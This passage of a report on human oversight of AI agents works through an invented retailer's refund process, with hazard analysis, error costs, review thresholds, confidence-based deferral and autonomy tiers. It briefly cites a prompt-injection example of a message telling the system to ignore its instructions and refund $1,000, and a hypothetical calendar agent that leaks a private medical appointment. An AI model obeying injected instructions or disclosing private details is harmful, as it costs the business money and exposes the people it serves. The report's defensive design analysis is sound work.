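*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful example for office work, a hypothetical calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. When a user's appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The harm comes from combining tools that each work correctly.

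To anticipate such harms, Doshi and colleagues list everyone affected, including the other people at the meeting, and ask what each of them values. For each value, they identify a possible loss, such as a leak of private information for a user who values privacy. They then write rules for software outside the agent to enforce, such as a rule that keeps private details out of emails. In a formal model of the calendar agent, the rules blocked the leak and still allowed ordinary rescheduling. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

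*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include emailing a report with unresolved validation errors, and producing two documents with different versions of the model without anyone noticing. A refund agent could have a similar problem if its supplier changed the model between two cases.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes "AI-FMEA", a version of FMEA for AI that links each failure mode to its causes, observable signals and controls. For agents, it adds failures in planning and action. It also covers human and organisational causes, such as unclear rules about when to escalate a case.

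The retailer can combine the two methods. STPA produces a better list of possible errors, and FMEA provides a form for recording each error with its cause and effect. Neither method requires the retailer to multiply the ratings.

### Hard cases

Suppose the system sends a customer's $60 refund to someone else. The bank recalls the payment nine days later and the right customer gets the money, but by then the customer has gone overdrawn and paid a $35 fee. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a compensable action can still do serious harm before it is corrected. The severity rating therefore has to include that harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) is stricter and classes all movements of funds as irreversible.

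Messages are even harder to take back. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the reader may remember it. They suggest that agents should never take irreversible actions on their own. Applied literally, this would stop a system from telling customers that their refund is on its way. Most such letters are almost harmless, but a letter that accuses an honest customer of fraud is harmful. Since both are irreversible, the retailer can't distinguish them by reversibility alone and should rate routine letters and letters about fraud separately.

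An error can also look harmless when it happens but cause a loss several steps later. Suppose the system reads order 48213 as 48231 at the first step. The eligibility check and the amount are both correct for order 48231, so at the fifth step the system pays $60 that isn't owed. Errors seem to spread like this often in agent software. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 software repositories and found that failures rarely stayed within one component. The rating for the reading step should therefore include the $60 loss it can cause later.

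The number of misreadings that lead to a wrong payment depends on who handles the steps in between. Say the system misreads 100 requests a month, and the employee who checks eligibility notices 90 of them because the product doesn't match the customer's message. Ten wrong payments get through, at a cost of $600. If the system then takes over the eligibility check and looks only at the order number, all 100 could get through, at a cost of $6,000, even though the reading step hasn't changed. The retailer should therefore rate the earlier steps again whenever it promotes a step.

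Small errors can add up in the same unnoticed way. If the system left a $1.50 delivery charge out of every refund, few customers would write in about it. But 8,300 customers a month pass through the step that sets the amount, so together they would lose $12,450 a month. After three months the total would be $37,350, about as much as 25 wrongly closed accounts. An employee who forgets the charge will probably remember it the next time, but a software fault can repeat in every similar case.

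In that example the retailer gains from the error, and it also saves $60 whenever it refuses a valid refund. If it counted only its own losses, a system that refused everyone would look excellent. Account closures have the same problem. Suppose $400 of the $1,500 is the retailer's lost profit and $1,100 is the customer's lost store credit and warranties. Counting only the $400 would make a wrong closure look about as bad as seven wrong refunds instead of 25.

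The car industry's handbook, VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), addresses this by having a process FMEA rate severity for the company's own plant and, where known, for the plant that receives the part and for the end user. Doshi and colleagues' list of affected people also extends the rating beyond the company. The retailer's raters will still be its own employees, so they should at least ask the staff who handle complaints how these errors affect customers.

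### The consequence table for the refund process

The table below rates one important error for each refund step and divides letters into two kinds. The ratings ignore any protection from human approval. All the figures are invented, including the 60 fraud flags and five account closures a month. The last column gives the number of cases that pass through the step before the error is discovered, assuming a 30-day month. This is an upper limit on the number of cases affected, because a fault may affect only some of them.

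| Step and error | Severity per case | Reversibility | Time until discovery | Cases exposed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request: opens the wrong order | $60 if it leads to a wrong payment | Easy to correct before payment, hard afterwards | 3 days, through complaints | 1,000 |
| Check eligibility: accepts an invalid return | $60 | Easy to correct before payment, hard afterwards | 30 days, at the monthly stock count | 9,600 |
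| Investigate exceptions: refuses a valid claim | $60, which the customer loses | The retailer can pay late, but the customer has had to wait | 90 days, in the quarterly audit | 3,000 |
| Set the amount: omits the delivery charge | $1.50, which the customer loses | The retailer can pay the difference | 90 days, in the quarterly audit | 24,900 |
| Pay: sends the refund twice | $60 | Hard, because the customer has to return it | 7 days, when staff check the bank records | 2,065 |
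| Write a routine letter: gives the wrong payment date | Close to nothing | Impossible to unsend, but easy to correct | 3 days, through complaints | 1,000 |
| Write about suspected fraud: accuses an honest customer | No reliable dollar figure | Impossible to unsend, and an apology may not help | 3 days, through complaints | 6 |
| Flag suspected fraud: flags an honest customer | Little by itself, $1,500 if it leads to a closure | Easy, because an employee can remove the flag | 90 days, in the quarterly audit | 180 |
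| Close the account: shuts out an honest customer | $1,500 | Staff can reopen the account, but the customer may have left | 7 days, through complaints | 1 |

Wrongly closing an account does by far the most harm per case. But if a fault doubled every payment for a week, the retailer would lose $123,900, compared with $1,500 for the one account closed in that time. The retailer needs both figures to set the autonomy level for each step. Capping the number of payments would limit the loss from doubled refunds, but capping closures would not help the one customer who had already lost their account.

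## Choosing a fixed workflow, a model call or an agent

A double payment costs the retailer the same whatever software caused it, but some kinds of software are more likely to cause one. Before deciding how much a system may do alone, the retailer therefore has to decide what kind of system should carry out each step. It has three options:

- A fixed workflow is ordinary code or rules that carry out a step the same way every time.
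- A model call is one request to a language model whose output fills a set place in a fixed workflow. The model doesn't choose what happens next.
- An agent, as defined earlier, chooses its own sequence of actions and tools.

### Who chooses the next action

This report's definition of an agent is based on Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), which contrasts agents with workflows, where code written in advance directs the models and tools. Anthropic's "workflow" covers both what this report calls fixed workflows and what it calls model calls. This report separates the two because a language model, unlike code, may give different outputs for the same input. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever they could, but the same model still succeeded at a task on some runs and failed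 on others.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* makes the same distinction as Anthropic. A chatbot or classifier that contains a language model isn't an agent unless the model controls the work.

Suppose a customer writes, "The kettle leaks and I want my money back." A fixed workflow can't interpret that sentence, so the retailer would have to give customers a form that asks for an order number and offers a menu of reasons. With a model call, the customer can write freely, and the model returns an order number and one of five reasons. Code then confirms that the order belongs to this customer and sends the case to the eligibility check. An agent would receive the message, a set of tools and the goal of settling the claim. It might look up the order and then ask for a photo, but take different steps for the next customer.

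The choice also limits what an error or an attack can do. One of OpenAI's examples is a message that tells the system to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. If the model can return only an order number and a reason, the message can at worst make it return the wrong ones. That could still lead to a wrong $60 refund later, but an agent with a payment tool might pay out the $1,000.

### Five questions for each step

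A team can choose between the three by asking these questions about each step, in this order:

1. Can someone write the rule down? If staff can state a rule that covers nearly every case, and the data it needs are already in fields such as dates and prices, a fixed workflow should apply it.
2. Is the input unstructured but the path known? If the step involves reading letters or photos but the same thing always happens next, a model call is enough.
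3. Does the path depend on what the system finds along the way? If nobody can list the lookups in advance, because each result determines the next one, the step needs an agent.
4. Can someone check the result cheaply? A check should cost less than doing the work again. If no such check exists, the team should narrow the output until one does, or leave the step with employees.
5. What does an error cost? Where the consequence rating is high, the team should pick the simpler of two workable options and withhold any tool that could cause the harm directly.

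The order favours the simplest option that works. Anthropic recommends adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. This advice runs against its short-term commercial interest, because it charges for the use of its models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also advises starting with workflows.

A process that involves hard decisions can still run as a fixed workflow if its steps are known in advance. Classifying goods for customs takes expert judgment, but *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) describes a system whose stages follow the levels of the tariff, from chapter to heading to subheading. Code fixes the order of the stages, and the model reasons, checks its work and recovers from mistakes within each one.

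OpenAI recommends agents more readily, for complex decisions such as refund approval, for rules that have become hard to maintain and for work that relies heavily on unstructured data. An agent may suit refund approval when it is treated as a single task, but once the retailer splits the process into steps, most of the complexity is in one step. In the retailer's invented log, only 1,000 of the 9,600 eligibility checks led to an investigation.

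### The choice for each refund step

The table applies the five questions to the eight refund steps, again with two kinds of letter.

| Step | Choice | Reason | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Model call | Customers write freely, but the eligibility check should always come next | Code confirms that the order belongs to the customer |
| Check eligibility | Fixed workflow | The returns policy is a rule about dates and order data | An employee can compare the dates in seconds |
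| Investigate exceptions | Agent | Each finding determines which record to look at next | No cheap check exists, so the agent must list the records behind its recommendation |
| Set the amount | Fixed workflow | The amount is the price plus delivery, minus any deduction for damage | Code compares the amount with what the customer paid |
| Pay | Fixed workflow | The amount and the account are already on the case | Code blocks a second payment unless someone has entered a second amount |
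| Write a routine letter | Model call | The letter has to answer what the customer asked | Code inserts the amount and the payment date itself |
| Write about suspected fraud | Fixed workflow | A false accusation is serious, so staff agree on standard wording in advance | An employee needs to check only the recipient and the facts of the case |
| Flag suspected fraud | Model call | Code can collect the same claim history for every customer, but the claims are free text | An employee reads the claims that the model cites |
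| Close the account | Fixed workflow | Staff can state the conditions, such as a confirmed fraud flag and no pending refund, and a mistake costs $1,500 | An employee can confirm each condition on the record |

The retailer uses an agent only for investigations. Decision mining found no useful rule for these cases that could be coded, and the lookups vary from case to case. A missing parcel might lead the agent from the delivery record to a neighbour's signature, while a broken kettle might lead it to a photo and then to other complaints about the same model. The agent can read these records and recommend whether a refund is due, but it has no payment tool.

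The retailer can calculate amounts in code only if warehouse workers record damage as a grade instead of a note in their shared spreadsheet. The change is probably worth the trouble, because Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation across all the models in a simulated customer service test.

The choice is less clear for fraud flags. OpenAI compares an agent analysing payment fraud to an experienced investigator and a traditional rules engine to a checklist. The retailer can get some of the investigator's advantage from a model call by giving the model a customer's whole claim history. An agent would be the better choice if flagged cases often turned out to depend on records outside that history.

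### How errors add up across steps

An investigated claim that ends in a refund and a fraud flag passes through seven of the eight steps. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent across steps, all seven are right with probability p⁷.

If each of the seven steps is right 99% of the time, about 93% of these cases are entirely right (0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93). At 95% per step, the share falls to about 70% (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). Out of 1,000 cases, about 68 would contain at least one error at 99% per step, and about 302 at 95%. To get 99% of cases entirely right, the retailer would need each step to be right about 99.86% of the time.

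This arithmetic is a reason to use code wherever it can do the job. In the table, only four of the seven steps use a language model. If those four are each right 95% of the time and the code makes no mistakes, the share of entirely correct cases rises from 70% to 81%. Code does make mistakes, but they tend to repeat, which makes them easier to reproduce and fix.

The calculation can be misleading because errors may not be independent. A long, ambiguous letter could confuse the model when it reads the request and again when it writes the reply. If each step is right 95% of the time, the share of entirely correct cases could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. It would be 95% if all the errors fell on the same cases, and 65% if no case had more than one error. Assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range.

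Checks are less effective, however, when errors are correlated. Anthropic suggests running some tasks several times and comparing the answers. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If the same misleading letters cause the error on every run, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time.

Systems can also catch and repair errors before the end. Anthropic warns that an agent's errors can compound, and recommends that agents check the results of their actions as they go and that workflows include checks between steps. Its later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, lists error recovery among agents' strengths. If checks caught and correctly repaired four out of five errors, a 5% error rate at each step would fall to 1%, and the seven-step figure would return to 93%.

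An agent can recover from a mistake only if it gets some sign that something went wrong. If it searches for an order that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and can try again. But if it pays the wrong customer, the payment confirmation it receives won't show the mistake.

The calculation also gives a wrong date in a letter the same weight as a wrong payment, so it can't replace an estimate of the expected loss at each step.

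### What teams have built

Most teams seem to limit how many steps their agents take before a person intervenes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 case studies and a survey, carried out between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 respondents who answered a question about how far their agents run alone, 68% reported at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. These are steps in an agent's run, so a single investigation in the refund process could include several.

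In 16 of the 20 case studies, the team defined the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one system that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent works on its own within each task but can't change the overall goals. Only one team let an agent explore without such a structure, in an isolated test environment with strict checks on the results.

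The teams told Pan and colleagues that they had given up some capability for control. This is good evidence of what builders considered necessary in 2025, but weaker evidence that they were right, because the study didn't compare their designs with less constrained ones on the same work. The sample also leaned towards the researchers' professional networks, and the researchers caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates.

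*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes one such design, a platform that helps staff at the Chinese technology company Tencent run recommender systems, the software that decides which products or offers to show each customer. The platform follows the principle of "autonomy at decision points, not over pipelines". Code sets the sequence from preparing data to training and evaluating a model, and a language model makes limited choices within that sequence.

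If training fails, for example, code collects the error logs and sends them to the language model. The model returns a probable cause, suggested new settings and a confidence score. An operator then approves the suggestion, rejects it or supplies different settings. When the confidence score is below 0.4, the operator can't approve the suggestion and has to write the settings by hand. In this report's terms, the diagnosis is a model call, although Ao and colleagues call the platform an agent.

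Ao and colleagues tested this approval process for eight days in March 2026, with 16 runs from two test accounts. Nine runs finished, three stopped at the training stage, three stopped earlier and one was still waiting for a decision when the pilot ended. The pilot was enough to show that the software works, but far too small to show how often the diagnoses are right, which they had not yet measured.

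The wider platform ran for 78 days and made 1,624 tool calls, of which 78.6% succeeded, or about 84% if calls that correctly reported that data weren't ready count as successes. The researchers recall that setting up a new business line took about three days instead of 14, but they have no controlled comparison. The design is a useful example of confining a model to decision points, but there is little evidence so far that this improves results.

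### Will better models make the structure unnecessary?

Sorting the steps could be wasted effort. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power work best in the long run. If that applies here, the retailer might spend months designing workflows, only for next year's model to handle a whole claim better by itself.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found a similar result in machine learning engineering. A harness is the program that controls when a model is called and what happens to its answers. They compared four elaborate harnesses with a single long session of a coding agent that had only a few tools, using the same model, hardware and 24-hour limit, on 30 tasks built from data science competitions. With GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, the single session earned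 a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best elaborate harness.

Letting the model read files and run code itself brought by far the largest gain. Adding search strategies or teams of agents brought no significant improvement. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one elaborate harness did better on average than the plain session, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This fits the idea that weaker models benefit from structure that stronger ones don't need.

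Results for coding agents in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) point the same way. Success rates ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across six harnesses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% across three harnesses with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Some of the narrowing may come from comparing fewer harnesses.

Other recent work suggests that structure stays useful for longer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that supplied procedures still made a difference with GPT-5.6 Sol. One small addition raised average scores on two benchmarks, although its effects on a third were small and mixed. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) offers a theoretical reason: a model that can carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation by itself.

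The competition results don't transfer easily to refunds. A competition entrant can make many bad attempts without harming anyone and submit the best one, but every attempt at the retailer's payment step has consequences. The harnesses in these studies also exist mainly to help a model find better answers, whereas much of the retailer's structure exists to limit the damage from a wrong answer. A better model needs less help, but an investigation still doesn't require a payment tool, and a better model would do little to improve a comparison of two dates.

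The argument is more persuasive for the investigation step. The retailer shouldn't spend months scripting the order of lookups when a capable agent may choose a better one. Elaborate scripts can also tie a company to an old model. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to keep running older models because newer ones broke workflows built around the old models' behaviour.

### Success half the time and dependable success

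On long tasks, an agent can be capable without being dependable. A coding agent that works alone for 24 hours and earns a medal in 62.5% of competitions is impressive, but it fails to earn one in more than a third of them. On a second benchmark, of open scientific research tasks, the plain session tested by Brilliantov and colleagues beat the best published result on 21.7% of tasks with GLM 5.2 and 26.7% with Kimi K3. Those figures count the best submission from each run, even if the agent wouldn't have chosen it.

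An agent that succeeds half the time on a task has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. The 97% figure is useful to someone who can recognise a successful attempt and discard the others. A customer requesting a refund gets one attempt, so half of these customers would get the wrong result.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this difference by running each task five times. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. The score measures consistency separately from accuracy, so a task that always fails scores 1, just like one that always succeeds. A task that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36.

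The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its overall reliability score combines an agent's consistency, how well the agent copes with changes such as a reworded request, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. This score improved only slightly despite large gains in accuracy, rising moderately in the customer service simulation and hardly at all in a test of general assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

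The researchers suggest that the more structured customer service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but they don't rule out other explanations. That would support using a fixed workflow for the retailer where possible. However, the customer service test had only 26 tasks, and because each test used a single harness, the results can't show whether a different harness would have made the same models more dependable.

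Consistency makes errors easier to manage, though it doesn't by itself reduce the number of wrong refunds, which depends on the average success rate. Suppose a free agent gets 80 of the retailer's 1,000 monthly investigations wrong, with no discernible pattern. A more scripted version gets 100 wrong, but these are exactly the claims with no delivery scan. The retailer can send those 100 claims to employees and let the scripted version handle the other 900 without error.

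## Setting the autonomy level for each step

The kind of software used for a step and its autonomy level are separate choices. An agent investigating a claim can search delivery records for ten minutes and then only recommend a decision, which an employee accepts or rejects. A simpler system that writes each routine letter with a single model call can send the letters without anyone reading them first.

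The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes software at Bank of Singapore that can only make proposals. It reads clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents, then drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff validate the memo, and the software makes no decisions about credit or about accepting a client. A better model might write better drafts, but the bank would still have to grant it any further authority.

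### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help decide between approval mode and letting the system act alone. It needs four quantities:

- p is the error rate, the share of the system's proposals that are wrong.
- L is the loss when a wrong action takes effect.
- r is the cost of one review.
- d is the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer notices and stops.

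If the system acts alone, errors cost pL per case on average. If an employee reviews every case, the company pays r each time and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, so the average cost is r + p(1 − d)L. Acting alone is cheaper when

pL < r + p(1 − d)L

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives pdL < r. Here pdL is the loss that a review prevents on average, so a review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than it costs. In terms of the error rate, the system should act alone when

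p < r / (dL)

A review costs the invented retailer $2. If its reviewers catch 80% of wrong proposals, the limits are:

| Error | Loss per case | Acting alone is cheaper below an error rate of |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery charge left out | $1.50 | 167% |
| Wrong refund for a kettle | $60 | 4.2% |
| Wrong refund for a coffee machine | $140 | 1.8% |
| Wrong account closure | $1,500 | 0.17% |

At an error rate of 3%, errors in unreviewed $60 refunds cost an average of $1.80 per refund. Review raises the average cost to $2.36, with $2 for the review itself and $0.36 for missed errors. At an error rate of 1%, review lowers the average cost of a closure from $15 to $5.

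An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the 167% limit means that checking each case for a $1.50 error costs more than it saves, even if every case is wrong. The retailer still needs to find a fault that takes $1.50 from thousands of customers, but auditing a sample would do that far more cheaply than checking every case.

The retailer would have to test the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of wrong proposals. If they caught only 40%, the limit for a $60 refund would double to 8.3%. The limit would rise because review is less useful, not because the system is safer, and the best choice may then be to have employees decide the cases themselves.

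Suppose the system gets 1% of closures wrong and reviewers catch only 20% of those errors. A closure then costs an average of $15 without review and $14 with it. An employee who spends 15 minutes deciding the case from scratch costs $10, plus an average of $1.50 for errors if they get one case in a thousand wrong. The total of $11.50 is less than the cost of using the system with or without review.

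### What the rule leaves out

Review takes time as well as money. If waiting in a queue costs the retailer another 50 cents per refund in complaints and lost goodwill, the limit for a $60 refund rises from 4.2% to 5.2%.

Reviewers also reject some correct proposals. If they wrongly stop 1% of valid refunds and each of those customers loses $60, the limit rises to about 5.3%, before counting the cost of waiting. Both corrections favour letting the system act alone.

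The average error rate can also hide which customers the errors affect. Suppose the system gets 2% of refunds wrong overall, well below the limit, but 12% wrong for the tenth of customers who write in a second language. The rate for everyone else is then only about 0.9%. Applying the rule separately to each group would send the second-language claims to a reviewer. The retailer should check for such differences even where review costs more than it saves, because some customers can keep losing money even when the average is low.

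Rare, very large losses are the hardest to fit into the rule. If the $123,900 fault that doubles a week's payments has a 1% chance of happening in any month, it adds $1,239 to the expected monthly loss, or about 14 cents per payment. That hardly changes the calculation, but a small company might not survive the loss if the fault occurred.

### Acting, asking and deferring

The cost rule is a version of the reject option, a much older idea that lets a classifier decline to answer when it is too uncertain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits C. K. Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejections. The more cases a classifier rejects, the fewer errors it makes on the rest, but a person has to handle the rejected cases. The simplest version assumes that this person is always right. Setting d to 1 in the retailer's rule gives the same result: the system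 should act alone when p is below r/L, or 3.3% for a $60 refund.

Eric Horvitz added the option of asking the user in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was a program that reads an email and then schedules a meeting, asks the user whether to schedule one, or does nothing. It picks the option with the highest expected value, given the probability that the user wants a meeting. This produces two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and schedules the meeting above the upper one.

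The lower threshold is easy to forget in a scheme built around approvals, but it is needed because asking an employee also costs money. Suppose that catching a dishonest customer saves the retailer $50 and that an employee can always tell whether a suspicion is justified. If showing the employee a suspicion costs $2, the system should do so only when more than 4% of such suspicions turn out to be right.

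Research on learning to defer also considers what the person is good at. If the system and the employee both struggle with blurred photos of damaged goods, passing those photos to the employee achieves little. It may be better to send the employee claims about missing parcels, which the employee judges far more accurately than the system does, even if the system is less uncertain about those claims than about the photos.

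*To Defer or Not to Defer? Online Learning with LLMs and Congested Experts* (2026) considers deferral when experts are congested, which is a practical problem for the retailer too. If the retailer can pay for only 3,000 reviews a month, it should use them where they prevent the largest expected loss. A $200 refund with a 3% chance of error has an expected loss of $6, so the retailer should review it before a $30 refund with a 10% chance of error, which has an expected loss of $3.

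### Routing individual cases by confidence

So far, the rule has mostly used one error rate for a whole step. If the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, it can act alone on the others. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this for multiple-choice questions. The model gives an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Software adjusts the score using results from a separate set of questions, accepts the answer if the adjusted score reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers alone, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

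Take 10,000 invented refund proposals of $60 each. The system is wrong on 1% of the 6,000 cases where its confidence is above 98%, on 5% of the 3,000 where it is between 90% and 98%, and on 20% of the remaining 1,000. That makes 410 errors, or 4.1% overall. The monthly cost of reviews and errors depends on where the retailer sets the threshold:

| The system acts alone on | Coverage | Risk | Monthly cost |
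|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0% | None | $24,920 |
| Cases above 98% confidence | 60% | 1.0% | $15,800 |
| Cases above 90% confidence | 90% | 2.3% | $17,000 |
| All cases | 100% | 4.1% | $24,600 |

The step's overall error rate is just below the 4.2% limit, so the cost rule would let the system act alone on every case. Sending the less confident cases to an employee saves another $8,800 a month. A 90% confidence threshold would still let the system act alone on 3,000 cases with a 5% error rate, which are cheaper to review, even though the error rate across all the cases it handles alone would be only 2.3%.

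All this depends on calibrated confidence scores, meaning scores that match how often the system is right. For example, the system should be right in 95% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence. If the scores are calibrated, designers can convert the error limits into confidence thresholds of about 95.8% for a $60 refund, 98.2% for a $140 refund and 99.8% for an account closure.

If the system is overconfident, the savings can disappear. Suppose its confidence scores imply an average error rate of 2% on 8,000 refunds a month, but the true rate is 7%. The retailer would expect 160 errors and get 560. With review, each of the 8,000 refunds would have cost $2.84, including missed errors, instead of $4.20, so trusting the scores would cost an extra $10,880 a month.

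In its review of earlier research, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the confidence language models express in words is often too high, and that their raw confidence scores can become unreliable when the questions change. The retailer's scores could become unreliable after Christmas, when claims about unwanted gifts replace the ordinary returns it used to calibrate them.

There is better evidence that the scores contain useful information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) calibrated the answer probabilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 separate trials. The calibrated probabilities predicted which answers would be wrong and when the model would decline to answer. The effect of confidence on declining was about ten times as large as that of alternatives such as question difficulty. The finding covers only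 one older model, and calibrated probabilities differ from a score that a model states in words.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets a threshold by measuring the error rate among accepted answers on a calibration set. It adds a margin for the set's limited size and chooses the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. With high probability, the average error rate among accepted answers then stays within the target. As the refund example shows, an acceptable average can still include a group of cases that would be cheaper to review.

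Such a limit can apply to all cases or only to those on which the system acts alone, and the two are easy to confuse. With the 98% threshold in the example, 60 unreviewed refunds are wrong, which is 0.6% of all 10,000 cases but 1% of the cases on which the system acted alone. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that some methods control only errors as a share of all cases, a figure that looks better the more often the system declines to answer.

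A confidence score on an agent's final answer may come too late, because the agent may already have done something it can't undo. *ReDAct* (2026) instead applies an uncertainty threshold during the run. In text-based environments, a small model makes most of the decisions and passes uncertain ones to a larger, more expensive model. *ReDAct* set the threshold on 100 runs, aiming for an average of five calls to the larger model per run. A retailer could also send uncertain decisions to a larger model before involving an employee, but the larger model might make the same mistakes as the small one.

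These methods estimate how likely an error is, so L still has to come from the consequence rating. They also assume nobody is trying to fool the system. A dishonest customer may write a claim that the model gets wrong with high confidence, and if it works once, others can copy it.

### Quadrants, tiers and settings for each task

Most organisations don't know how often errors will occur or be caught when they start, so practical schemes tend to rely on how serious an error would be and whether it could be undone. Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT services company Wipro, proposes four settings in an opinion piece for the *Financial Express*. The refund examples in the table are invented.

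| Consequence | Reversibility | Arun's setting | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A person authorises the action | Closing an account |
| High | High | The agent may act within limits if detection and rollback are robust | Flagging a customer for fraud, which could lead to a closure |
| Low | Low | Narrow permissions and checks before the action | Sending a routine letter |
| Low | High | The agent acts alone within tested limits | Opening a case |

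The quadrants are easy to explain to a manager, and Arun applies them to individual actions instead of whole workflows. But they don't account for the number of cases affected, so a $60 payment falls in the same quadrant as the routine letter, despite the damage a fault could do if it were repeated across many payments.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agent actions into three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions need approval. Software at the gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, so the agent can't skip an approval by misreading its instructions.

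Each approval request should include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the case history. If nobody responds in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or the system should fall back to a safe default. That default needs some thought because holding a payment, for example, protects the retailer but leaves the customer without a refund.

Taken literally, AWS's top tier would also require approval for every routine letter. The "notify" tier comes closest to limited autonomy, but a notification doesn't cap the damage. If 2,000 notifications arrive in a morning, the operator probably won't read them. AWS offers the scheme as guidance for its customers and reports no results from using it.

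In a case study for IMDA's framework, the business software company Dayos describes how it set an agent's autonomy for internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

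Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case shows that the tiers are workable but not that tasks are in the right tiers. The labels are also ambiguous, because access requests are in the lowest tier and changes to permissions are in the highest, though granting access usually means changing someone's permissions.

Software teams can set different autonomy levels for different kinds of work. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*. An agent works without supervision when it applies dependency patches (small updates to outside code that a program relies on), because automated tests and a security scanner check the result. On ordinary features, it works alone but must ask when the specification is ambiguous, and a person reviews the evidence at the end. For changes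 to authentication, the code that controls who can log in, a person must approve the plan first and then review each step.

After a quarter, the dependency patches have caused no incidents, but two authentication changes have raised serious questions. The team revises the autonomy level for dependency patches and keeps the one for authentication changes. Díaz and colleagues recommend recording these decisions in a shared, versioned document, so that the level doesn't depend on who is working that day.

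Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, sets permissions by type of action. According to IMDA, it can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. A suspicious variation on an approved command triggers a new request. Lasting permissions reduce interruptions, but a single click can cover hundreds of later actions. The person clicking should know whether they are approving one action or a whole class of them.

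### Levels for the refund process

The retailer can combine the cost rule with these schemes. The table gives the highest autonomy level it might let each step reach at first, if the evidence supports it.

| Step | Highest level at first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Unattended operation | Code checks that the order belongs to the customer |
| Check eligibility | Unattended operation | The rule is explicit, and unclear cases go to an investigation |
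| Investigate exceptions | Approval mode | No cheap check exists, and employees often disagree with any simple rule |
| Set the amount | Unattended operation | Small errors don't justify a review of each case, but an audit has to look for repeated ones |
| Pay | Limited autonomy | A $100 cap on each payment and a daily cap limit the damage |
| Write a routine letter | Unattended operation | Code inserts the amount and date |
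| Write about suspected fraud | Approval mode | An apology may not repair a false accusation |
| Flag suspected fraud | Approval mode | Reviewing 60 flags a month costs only $120 |
| Close the account | Approval mode | Reviewing five closures a month costs only $10 |

Reviewing all 10,000 routine letters would cost the retailer $20,000 a month, but reviewing every fraud flag and account closure would cost only $130, largely because there are far fewer of them.

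### Ceilings in guidance and law

A ceiling is the highest autonomy level a step may have, however good the system's record. Some organisations set their own ceilings, while others follow official guidance or the law.

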